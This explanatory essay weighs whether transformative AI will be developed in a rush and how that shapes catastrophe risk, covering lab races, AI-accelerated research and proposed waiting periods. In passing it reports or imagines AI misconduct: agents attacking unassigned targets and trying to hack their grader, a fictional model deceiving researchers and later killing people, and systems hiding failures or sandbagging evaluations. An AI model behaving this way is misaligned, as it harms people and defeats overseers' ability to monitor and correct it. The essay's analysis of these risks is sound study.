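# Will transformative AI be developed in a rush, and how much does the risk of catastrophe depend on it?

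## What counts as rushed development, and how it enters a risk estimate

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most scientific research. Experts disagree about how dangerous its arrival would be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never have the abilities needed to cause it, or that monitoring will expose dangerous behaviour early enough to prevent it.

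Part of the disagreement about the risk of catastrophe concerns the developers more than the systems they build. Developers might race close rivals with only weeks to spare, or they might have the time and the mutual agreements they need to hold a system back until it meets a safety standard. Any single number for the risk depends on an assumption about which of these will happen, whether or not the forecaster states it. That assumption is hard to pin down because people use "rushed" to mean at least four different things.

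### The basic terms

Since 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most people who encountered this definition pictured something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On his charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* points out that some writers also apply the term to change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Estimates of catastrophic risk generally concern the larger changes in Open Philanthropy's definition. The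 term describes AI's effects, unlike "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which describes AI able to match or exceed human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks.

Alignment, loosely, means that an AI system reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that the literature has many definitions, some of which conflict. A common one covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. Since scientists do not know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, most research deals with behaviour alone. Misalignment can arise by accident. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

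Much of the worry is about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or never. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others apply only to systems far beyond today's. It proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Even permanent loss of control need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists humanity surviving with no say in its future as one possible result. Two people who give different probabilities of "catastrophe" may therefore be forecasting different events.

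The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must hold together for loss of control to occur: a system is able to undermine human control, it has a propensity to do so, and its deployment gives it the opportunity. Haste could affect the last two in particular. A developer short of time has less chance to find and correct a bad propensity, and more reason to give a system broad permissions before the necessary safeguards exist.

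### Four meanings of "rushed"

In the plainest sense, development is rushed if few years remain before transformative AI exists. Forecasters call their estimates of this time "timelines", and short timelines leave less time for research, legislation and training the people who do either. But even if we knew that transformative AI was five years away, we would still know little about how the work will go in the fifth year.

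Whether development is rushed depends partly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it. Takeoff might last years or weeks, whenever it starts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at his company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two outsiders who do not fully accept the argument, tries to reconstruct it. The central claim is that a month during takeoff is more useful for safety than a month before it, because researchers can by then experiment on very powerful systems and governments tend to regulate what they can already see. Someone who believes this could expect transformative AI soon and still think there will be enough time for the most important safety work. A reader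 objected in a comment on the essay that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and one of the writers agreed that nobody can straightforwardly choose a slow takeoff. Long timelines with a fast takeoff are also possible. If a month-long takeoff followed thirty quiet years, those years would do little to help the safety staff working through that month.

A third sense of "rushed" is that a rival is close behind. Lead time is how long the leading developer could stop before its nearest competitor caught up, and the developer can use it to pause and work on safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one way to do this on its Alignment Science Blog. Staff audit a system while they are building it. If they see signs of misalignment, they try to roughly identify the cause, rewind part of the training and try again, until the system appears well aligned or the failures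 repeat so consistently that they need another plan. A company with a three-week lead might have time for only one or two rounds of this, while a year could be enough for many.

A company's willingness to slow down does not make up for a short lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead and whose leaders would make large sacrifices to slow down for several months and reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The planners still do not expect a high degree of safety, because they judge these resources inadequate. But a lead matters much less once rivals have agreed to wait. Two companies a week apart would have plenty of time under an agreement that each trusted the other to keep.

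The fourth sense concerns how much of the safety tax a developer is willing to bear. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is whatever extra a developer must spend or give up to make a system safe. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* explains that the word "tax" can mislead, since it covers developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. EA Forum's entry on the subject credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to respond, by getting developers to bear the tax or by doing research that lowers it.

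*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) is one attempt to define the tax exactly. It assumes that a model represents properties such as safety as directions in a high-dimensional space. The tax rate is the squared projection of the safety direction onto the subspace that carries the model's capabilities. For a direction of length one, this equals cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the direction and the subspace. The rate is zero if the two are at right angles, which means safety doesn't reduce performance, and one if the safety direction lies wholly inside the subspace. The definition covers only lost performance and leaves out delay, which is the part of the tax that a race makes hardest to accept.

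*Safety tax functions* instead treats the tax as a ratio, the amount a developer must spend on safety for each unit it spends on capabilities, at a given level of capability. Some problems need to be solved only once, as error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, while others, such as computer security, need continued spending as the technology advances. The required ratio can therefore rise, peak and fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adequate safety costs 5% of capability spending today and 40% at some point during takeoff. A developer who will never spend more than 10% looks responsible now but will fall far short later, even though its limit hasn't changed. Safety is also a matter of degree, so the ratio developers are willing to pay implies a level of risk they are willing to accept.

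These four conditions often occur together, which is probably why one word is used for all of them, but any one of them can occur without the others. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, thinks it plausible that a company with a clear lead will take little care over misalignment. Such a company would have time to be careful but would not use it. Its development would seem unhurried to an observer who measured only its lead over the second-place company, but rushed to an engineer inside it who wanted another month of testing.

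### Developers who want to be careful and cannot be

Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes four regimes by how much effort and goodwill a developer has available for reducing misalignment risk.

The "safety case" regime is at the cautious end. It is named after the structured argument an engineer uses to show that a system is safe enough to run. In Shlegeris's definition, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to subvert the safety measures. He thinks competition is fairly likely to keep developers from holding themselves to this standard.

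In the "rushed reasonable developer" regime, the people in charge take the risk seriously but are in a great hurry, so they apply safety measures less carefully and can seldom err on the side of caution. The "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In "existential war", a developer is fighting an enemy whose victory it considers as bad as an AI takeover. Shlegeris thinks much more aggressive choices make sense in that case.

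The rushed reasonable developer matters most for the question of how far risk depends on conditions, because this developer has good intentions and the danger remains. A later essay by Shlegeris, Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, describes a purer case, in which the developer shares every belief and preference of the person who wants safety but is still constrained by its circumstances. In the essay's example, the developer has a competitor a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. A developer with a year's lead can therefore count as rushed if the work needs longer than that.

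Suppose another month of testing would lower the chance of a catastrophe from such a company's own system by two percentage points. During that month a less careful rival would draw closer, raising the chance of a catastrophe from the rival's system by three points. A company that wants to minimise the total risk would release its system now, knowing that it is less safe than it could be. In the essay's terms, it would accept more "action risk", the risk from what its own AI does, to avoid "inaction risk", the risk from what happens if it holds back.

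If a company lacks the will to be careful, evidence of danger or employees' threats to leave may persuade it. A reasonable developer that is rushed already accepts the need for care, so it needs safety measures that take fewer resources, a longer lead, or an agreement that also binds its rival. It may even have a safety reason to speed up its own research, since, according to Redwood Research's analysis, a more capable developer can put more resources into safety. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker than it sounds, because advances leak between companies.

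The definition is awkward, though, because the constraint depends partly on what the developer believes about its rival. If the rival is slower than the developer believes, or at least as careful as the developer, then the developer was free to wait and did not know it. A company that simply prefers to go fast also has a strong incentive to describe itself as reasonable but rushed. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such a company from one that is actually rushed, at least until waiting would sacrifice little and the company that prefers speed still does not wait.

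### The formula

Let "rushed" stand for development in which even a developer that wants to be careful lacks the time or freedom to apply the safety measures it thinks necessary. Let "careful" stand for development in which training and deployment wait until the system meets agreed safety standards, whether through one developer's restraint or through coordination. If every possible future falls under exactly one of these headings, then

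P(catastrophe) = P(rushed) × P(catastrophe | rushed) + P(careful) × P(catastrophe | careful)

The upright bar means "given", so P(catastrophe | rushed) is the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that development is rushed. The overall risk is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each set of conditions is. Since P(careful) is 1 − P(rushed), the same formula can take a more useful shape:

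P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | careful) + P(rushed) × [P(catastrophe | rushed) − P(catastrophe | careful)]

The term outside the brackets is the level of risk that remains even when people take care, and the brackets contain the gap between that level and the risk when they rush. Two forecasters can disagree about the level, the gap, or how likely a rush is. The four forecasters below and their numbers are made up.

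| Forecaster | P(rushed) | P(catastrophe given rushed) | P(catastrophe given careful) | Gap (points) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 30% | 5% | 25 | 25% |
| Ben | 20% | 30% | 5% | 25 | 10% |
| Chloe | 80% | 55% | 30% | 25 | 50% |
| Dev | 80% | 26% | 21% | 5 | 25% |

Ben is more optimistic than Ana only because he expects coordination. Evidence about treaties or company behaviour could bring their estimates together, while an experiment on alignment might not narrow the difference at all. Chloe agrees with Ana about how likely a rush is and how much risk it adds, but she thinks AI development is more dangerous whether or not it is rushed. Ana and Dev both put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, but if careful development were guaranteed, Ana's estimate would fall to 5% and Dev's only to 21%. They should therefore disagree sharply about the value of a slowdown, which readers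 can't tell from their overall estimates. A forecaster who thinks delay brings its own dangers could even estimate a lower risk from rushed development than from careful development.

A careless company with a comfortable lead doesn't fit neatly into either the rushed or the unrushed category, because it has time for safety measures but skips them. A forecaster can add a third term to the sum for this case, or count it as rushed because the company skips the same measures a rushed developer would. Under the second option, P(catastrophe | rushed) is an average over developers who can't take the time to be careful and those who choose not to, and two people who give the same figure may be assuming quite different mixes of the two.

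Conditional probabilities also don't measure how much risk rushing causes. Suppose governments agree to slow down only after a frightening accident. Careful development would then tend to occur in the worlds where alignment is hardest, and P(catastrophe | careful) would be high even if the slowdown had greatly reduced the risk. The gap between rushed and careful worlds can also overstate the benefit of slowing down, if the governments capable of an agreement also handle every other danger well. Some of the gap would then come from competent government, and a slowdown forced on less competent governments would reduce risk by less than the gap suggests.

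## The case that the transition will be rushed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. He and his colleagues put the chance that the United States and China will agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance, or do something similar, at only 5–20%. They would give rushed development most of the weight in the formula above.

Some people who recently left the laboratories share this worry. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", as Business Standard reported. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". The heads of the laboratories accept part of the argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks one or two extra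 years before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could substantially reduce the risk. He has proposed ways to get that time, so he presumably doesn't regard a rush as inevitable.

The argument has four premises, all of which could hold even if no company were reckless: rivals are close behind the leader, decision makers believe that arriving first is worth a great deal, AI is speeding up AI research and so leaving less time for safety work, and investors and governments reward speed.

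### Rivals are close

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" in such a race. If a company is four months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about a third of its lead, and a 90-day wait three quarters, unless its rivals had to wait too.

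Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close to closed models on some measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of model performance. This doesn't mean Moonshot has caught up with the leading American companies, because Anthropic released models stronger than its earlier ones five days later, and a single index can miss abilities that matter for research or security.

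Public rankings also leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has three internal models better than any the public has seen, so its lead over a rival's released model may be longer than it looks. But OpenAI reportedly has much stronger unreleased models as well, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the two companies are, and the companies themselves can't be confident either. A developer that is unsure of its lead may act as if it were short.

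Close competition alone doesn't show that companies will neglect safety. Airlines compete hard too, and passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash. The argument also needs a reason why the market would fail to reward care. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces give developers more reason to be cautious when a product harms its buyers, but too little when catastrophic accidents would mainly hurt other people. Trout adds that safety research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to competitors, so each company has an incentive to leave it to others. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues for more insurance, but the economic point doesn't depend on that remedy.

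Even this might not lead a particular company to neglect safety. But the case for a rush doesn't depend on neglect, because a company that funds safety generously can still run out of time.

### Decision makers think it matters who is first

The belief in a large prize is easiest to find in American politics. US Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". When heads of AI labs called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker.

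Amodei has given a more reluctant version of this argument. In an early 2025 interview, summarised in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he worried that if the United States and China were level at every stage, nothing would stop either side from pushing ahead. He proposed using export controls to secure a two-year lead over China, then using part of that time to work on safeguards. By his own November 2026 figures, the actual lead is rarely more than a year.

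A developer may want to be first for profit or power, or because it thinks someone worse will get there first otherwise. These motives lead to similar behaviour, since an executive who sincerely fears a careless rival may also release a system early.

This premise seems to conflict with the previous one, because if rivals can catch up cheaply within months, being first doesn't seem worth very much. The usual answer is that AI will eventually speed up AI research, so that a lead of a few months at the right moment becomes too large to close. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government races for this kind of advantage and tries to establish control over AI development worldwide. The paper lists many ways the plan could fail, including the government losing its lead, a war breaking out, misaligned systems escaping control, and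 the government finding no way to turn better AI into decisive power over other countries. Leaders could therefore be wrong to think that being first would give them a decisive advantage, but they would still hurry if they believed it.

### Whether China is racing

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the claim that the US and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that American talk of such a race goes beyond the evidence about China's intentions and could help to create one. If the US loosens its AI rules and restricts chip exports because it thinks China is racing, China has more reason to hurry, and its response then looks like proof that the US was right.

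China's published priorities give this objection some support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on getting industry, public services and consumers to use AI. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. A government can want AI to be widely used without believing that whoever first builds superintelligence will dominate the world.

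It is less clear that Chinese companies are in a national race for a decisive advantage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of a path to artificial superintelligence. But Chinese developers released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, which is an odd way to run such a race because it gives the results to the opponent. Publishing the weights makes more sense as a way to win customers and developers from expensive American products.

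Amodei said in the 2025 interview that China had shown little interest in American safety proposals. That could mean Beijing wants to win, thinks the danger is exaggerated, or distrusts the people making the proposals.

The dispute matters less for whether there will be a rush than for what could be done about it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be within months of each other if China did nothing. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, a law that binds only American companies could gain more time than the comparison of leads suggests. In that case, the belief that China would overtake those companies is one of the main obstacles to such a law, whether or not it is true.

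### AI is speeding up AI research

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's key result, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause this. It attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI's help with research.

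That conclusion is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a speedup of 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods, and only 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. This evidence does not show that every developer has doubled its pace.

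Counts of code are more striking but are weaker evidence about research. Anthropic reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, and that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. Standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled that output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old code. Some of his colleagues disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality, since an AI that wrote twice as many lines to do the same job would also raise the count.

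A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capabilities depend on better algorithms as well as on computing power. Let *s* be the growth rate that comes from algorithms and *c* the rate that comes from training compute, so that total growth is *s* + *c*. To double the total while *c* stays the same, algorithms must supply

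2(*s* + *c*) − *c* = 2*s* + *c*

If *c* is between half of *s* and *s*, algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 to 3 times faster, which is the range Cotra suggests. She widens it to 2 to 3 times because nobody knows exactly how much of the speed-up AI caused.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. Without more experiment compute, making progress two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Because easy ideas would run out sooner at that pace, she estimates that it would take perhaps ten times as much labour today, as if each researcher did ten days of work in one.

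Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model give a similar figure, saying they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This agreement offers only limited support because the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

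None of this means that AI research can now proceed without people. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening, and Amodei says that today's AI can't build its own successor without people. Anthropic staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting researchers. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

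For a loop to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI must add enough research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. A doubled pace is consistent with either such a loop or a single jump that later levels off. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it is not confident in that assessment.

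But the premise requires only that new models arrive faster than people can check them, not that the loop be fully automatic. For example, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development. In August 2026, it reported that its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time METR published the review on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models.

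AI can also speed up safety research. If it did so as much as it speeds up capabilities research, the shorter calendar might not matter, because each month would produce more safety work. Kokotajlo doubts this because a capable misaligned system may realise that it should conceal its failures, so some of the worst could stay hidden until it is too late. Researchers trying to make a system honest may not know whether their last attempt worked, whereas those trying to make a program faster can measure its speed and try again. METR's evidence of acceleration comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show that the less measurable parts of safety work have sped up as much.

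### Investors and governments reward speed

The race takes a great deal of money. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced plans at the White House to invest $500 billion in US computing infrastructure over four years. Once a company has spent on this scale, delay becomes expensive, because its chips lose value as newer ones appear, and its lenders and shareholders expect revenue from products that customers still consider the best available.

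Anthropic faced these expectations itself when it went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic described continuous, overlapping releases as essential to staying at the frontier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company also warned investors there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, so the warning shows that Anthropic thought investors might care, not that they would punish caution.

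So far, investors have not clearly punished laboratories for slowing down. Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November and its shares rose 16% that day, according to the Chinese version of the UA.News article. The shares also received a favourable broker's rating that day and were included in an index that many funds must follow, so it is hard to know how much of the rise was due to the delay. The article also quotes the journalist Reed Albergotti, who argues that a slowdown could help the laboratories because each advance costs more than the last and investors might prefer a clearer path to profit. Investors may well welcome an industry-wide slowdown, but it is harder to see why they would welcome one that let a competitor take the customers.

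US policy has mostly pushed in the same direction. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and calls it imperative that the US and its allies win. The administration has also encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, but this wouldn't necessarily slow development. They associate light regulation with racing between companies, and a US national project with an arms race between countries. They prefer an international halt, which may make them quicker to see the dangers in the alternatives. But they do describe one route to slower development that requires little trust, in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.

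### *AI 2027*, a rush in detail

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 to show how these pressures might work together. The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and its Chinese competitor DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to build the next. In January 2027 its system Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and a month later China steals the model. The theft shortens OpenBrain's lead and makes the US government more anxious to keep what is left of it.

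By September, Agent-4 is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Human researchers can no longer follow much of its work, so they rely on an older system, Agent-3, to monitor it. Then they find evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving them about alignment research. The safety team wants to stop using it and return to Agent-3, but DeepCent is only two months behind, and in that time Agent-4 could make around eight years' worth of progress.

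The warning reaches the people in charge, and some of them want to act on it. In one ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Technicians make quick changes that remove the visible signs of trouble, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 against. The government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power, which lengthens its lead and lets the company rebuild its systems so that people can monitor them.

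Kokotajlo's group wrote the story to make a danger vivid, so its agreement with their argument is not independent evidence for it. A reader could reject the theft, the deception or Agent-4's extraordinary speed and reach a different result. But the speed of AI-assisted research has kept pace with the story. Thezvi judges METR's findings to be several months ahead of the story's timeline, and Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times for algorithmic progress in October 2026 is close to what Agent-2 achieves in the scenario the following January. No comparable evidence supports the later jump to a year of progress each week. Without that jump, a two-month lead would still be short, but the engineers who found the first signs of deception would have a much less alien system to investigate.

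## The case that development will be coordinated and careful

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has also written a story in which the race stops. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, the US and Chinese governments agree to hold back, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group says that it is recommending Plan A, not predicting it, and that it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for.

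The case for expecting restraint rests on the incentives of companies and governments, because a plan isn't proof that anyone will follow it. The case doesn't assume that companies or governments will become less selfish.

### Why rivals might hold back

AI developers have a selfish reason to be careful, because a system that escaped human control would probably harm them along with everyone else. This differs from a race for a market or territory, where the winner at least keeps what it wins.

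Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country would win an AI race 80% of the time and its rival 20%. Racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while an enforced agreement to advance together carries 5%. Let winning be worth 1 to each country, losing 0, a tie 0.5 and a catastrophe −*L*. The leader can then expect

Racing: 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2*L* = 0.64 − 0.2*L*

Agreement: 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05*L* = 0.475 − 0.05*L*

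The leader does better under the agreement if *L* is greater than 1.1, meaning that the gap between losing and a catastrophe is slightly larger than the gap between winning and losing. Racing is worth 0.16 − 0.2*L* to the trailing country, so that country gains from the agreement even if it thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than losing. If Amodei's figures for the American lead are right, the trailing country is China.

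The leading country's choice depends heavily on how much danger it sees. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was 5% whether or not it raced, it would race, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Enforcement matters to both countries, because either might hope to win by cheating unnoticed while the other waited.

An agreement would also need few participants. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. If he is right, those two companies could slow most frontier development by themselves, though probably not for long, because other developers are only months behind. Governments with influence over two companies in the chip supply chain can also slow developers that never joined the agreement. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company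 that sells the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips that leading AI companies use.

Accidents can change what the leader believes about the danger. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. The attack and the speed of AI-assisted research convinced him that companies now had to slow down.

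Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him, according to Alberto. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of the newest model while its developer kept using it to build the next one.

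The attack did not persuade President Trump. This argument can work on governments only if an accident is bad enough to frighten them but mild enough for them to recover from. Such an accident might not happen if AI systems hide their misalignment.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds a commercial reason to expect restraint. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It presumably works best for practices that don't make a company fall behind its competitors in developing AI. Amodei concedes that Anthropic can do more to improve its rivals' practices when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field.

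### Amodei's evaluators, audits and speed limit

Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. His September essay proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. On 30 November he added five principles for US law.

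The evaluators would come from an organisation such as METR. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the terms Amodei offered. They would have a desk, a badge, a company computer and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and could publish without the company's editing. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. They could tell whether a company was keeping a promise to wait, because they would watch how it trains its models as well as test the finished ones.

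thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the laboratories haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Even full access helps the public less when a company redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's study.

The legal principles would require a developer to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, before its own staff use it, and before releasing it. The developer would also have to disclose serious incidents. A government agency or government-approved auditors would test the models. According to マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could then block a dangerous model's training, internal use, and release.

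thezvi worries that a company could satisfy such a law with paperwork. Anthropic, he points out, wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and has another that it treats as the real one. An auditor who can only comment on a risk report would not do much to slow a company in a hurry. The power to block training would, but only if the agency had staff who understood the models well enough to use it and defend the decision in court.

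The principle aimed most directly at a rush is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next generation. UA.News reports that an agency could extend the wait considerably, and that there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* contrasts the proposed waiting period with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

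The wait would matter most if AI-assisted research became extremely fast. Suppose each model could design and train its successor in a day. Without a wait, there could be 365 generations in a year. A 90-day wait would allow four, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 24. Researchers would also have at least the length of the wait to study each model before it helped build the next one.

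A waiting period would not limit how much better each generation could be, though, and the previous model could keep working during the wait. A company might also divide one large improvement into several small ones that each escape the rule. The exception for safety work is also a weak point, because the same experiment can make a model both more obedient and more useful. Tech Trenches objects that under Anthropic's voluntary version, the company decides which work counts as safety. A law would need evaluators or an agency to make that judgement.

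The last principle would slow the strongest models more generally. One way is to cap the computing power companies use to improve capabilities. Amodei prefers to let an agency set capability thresholds and stop the training or deployment of any model that reaches one without adequate safeguards. A computing cap is easier to check, but it limits capabilities less as algorithms improve. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely if the tests work and the model doesn't deliberately perform badly on them.

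Some critics want much more. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

### Altman and Brockman's adjustable limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal within hours of Amodei's second essay. They want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system would need a limit. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

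Developers would face a series of capability thresholds. Before crossing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient for the next level of capability. The first test would be whether people can reliably monitor the model's behaviour, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved.

To place the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the piece that actually came *i*th, then over *N* pieces

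perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and will publish its own progress.

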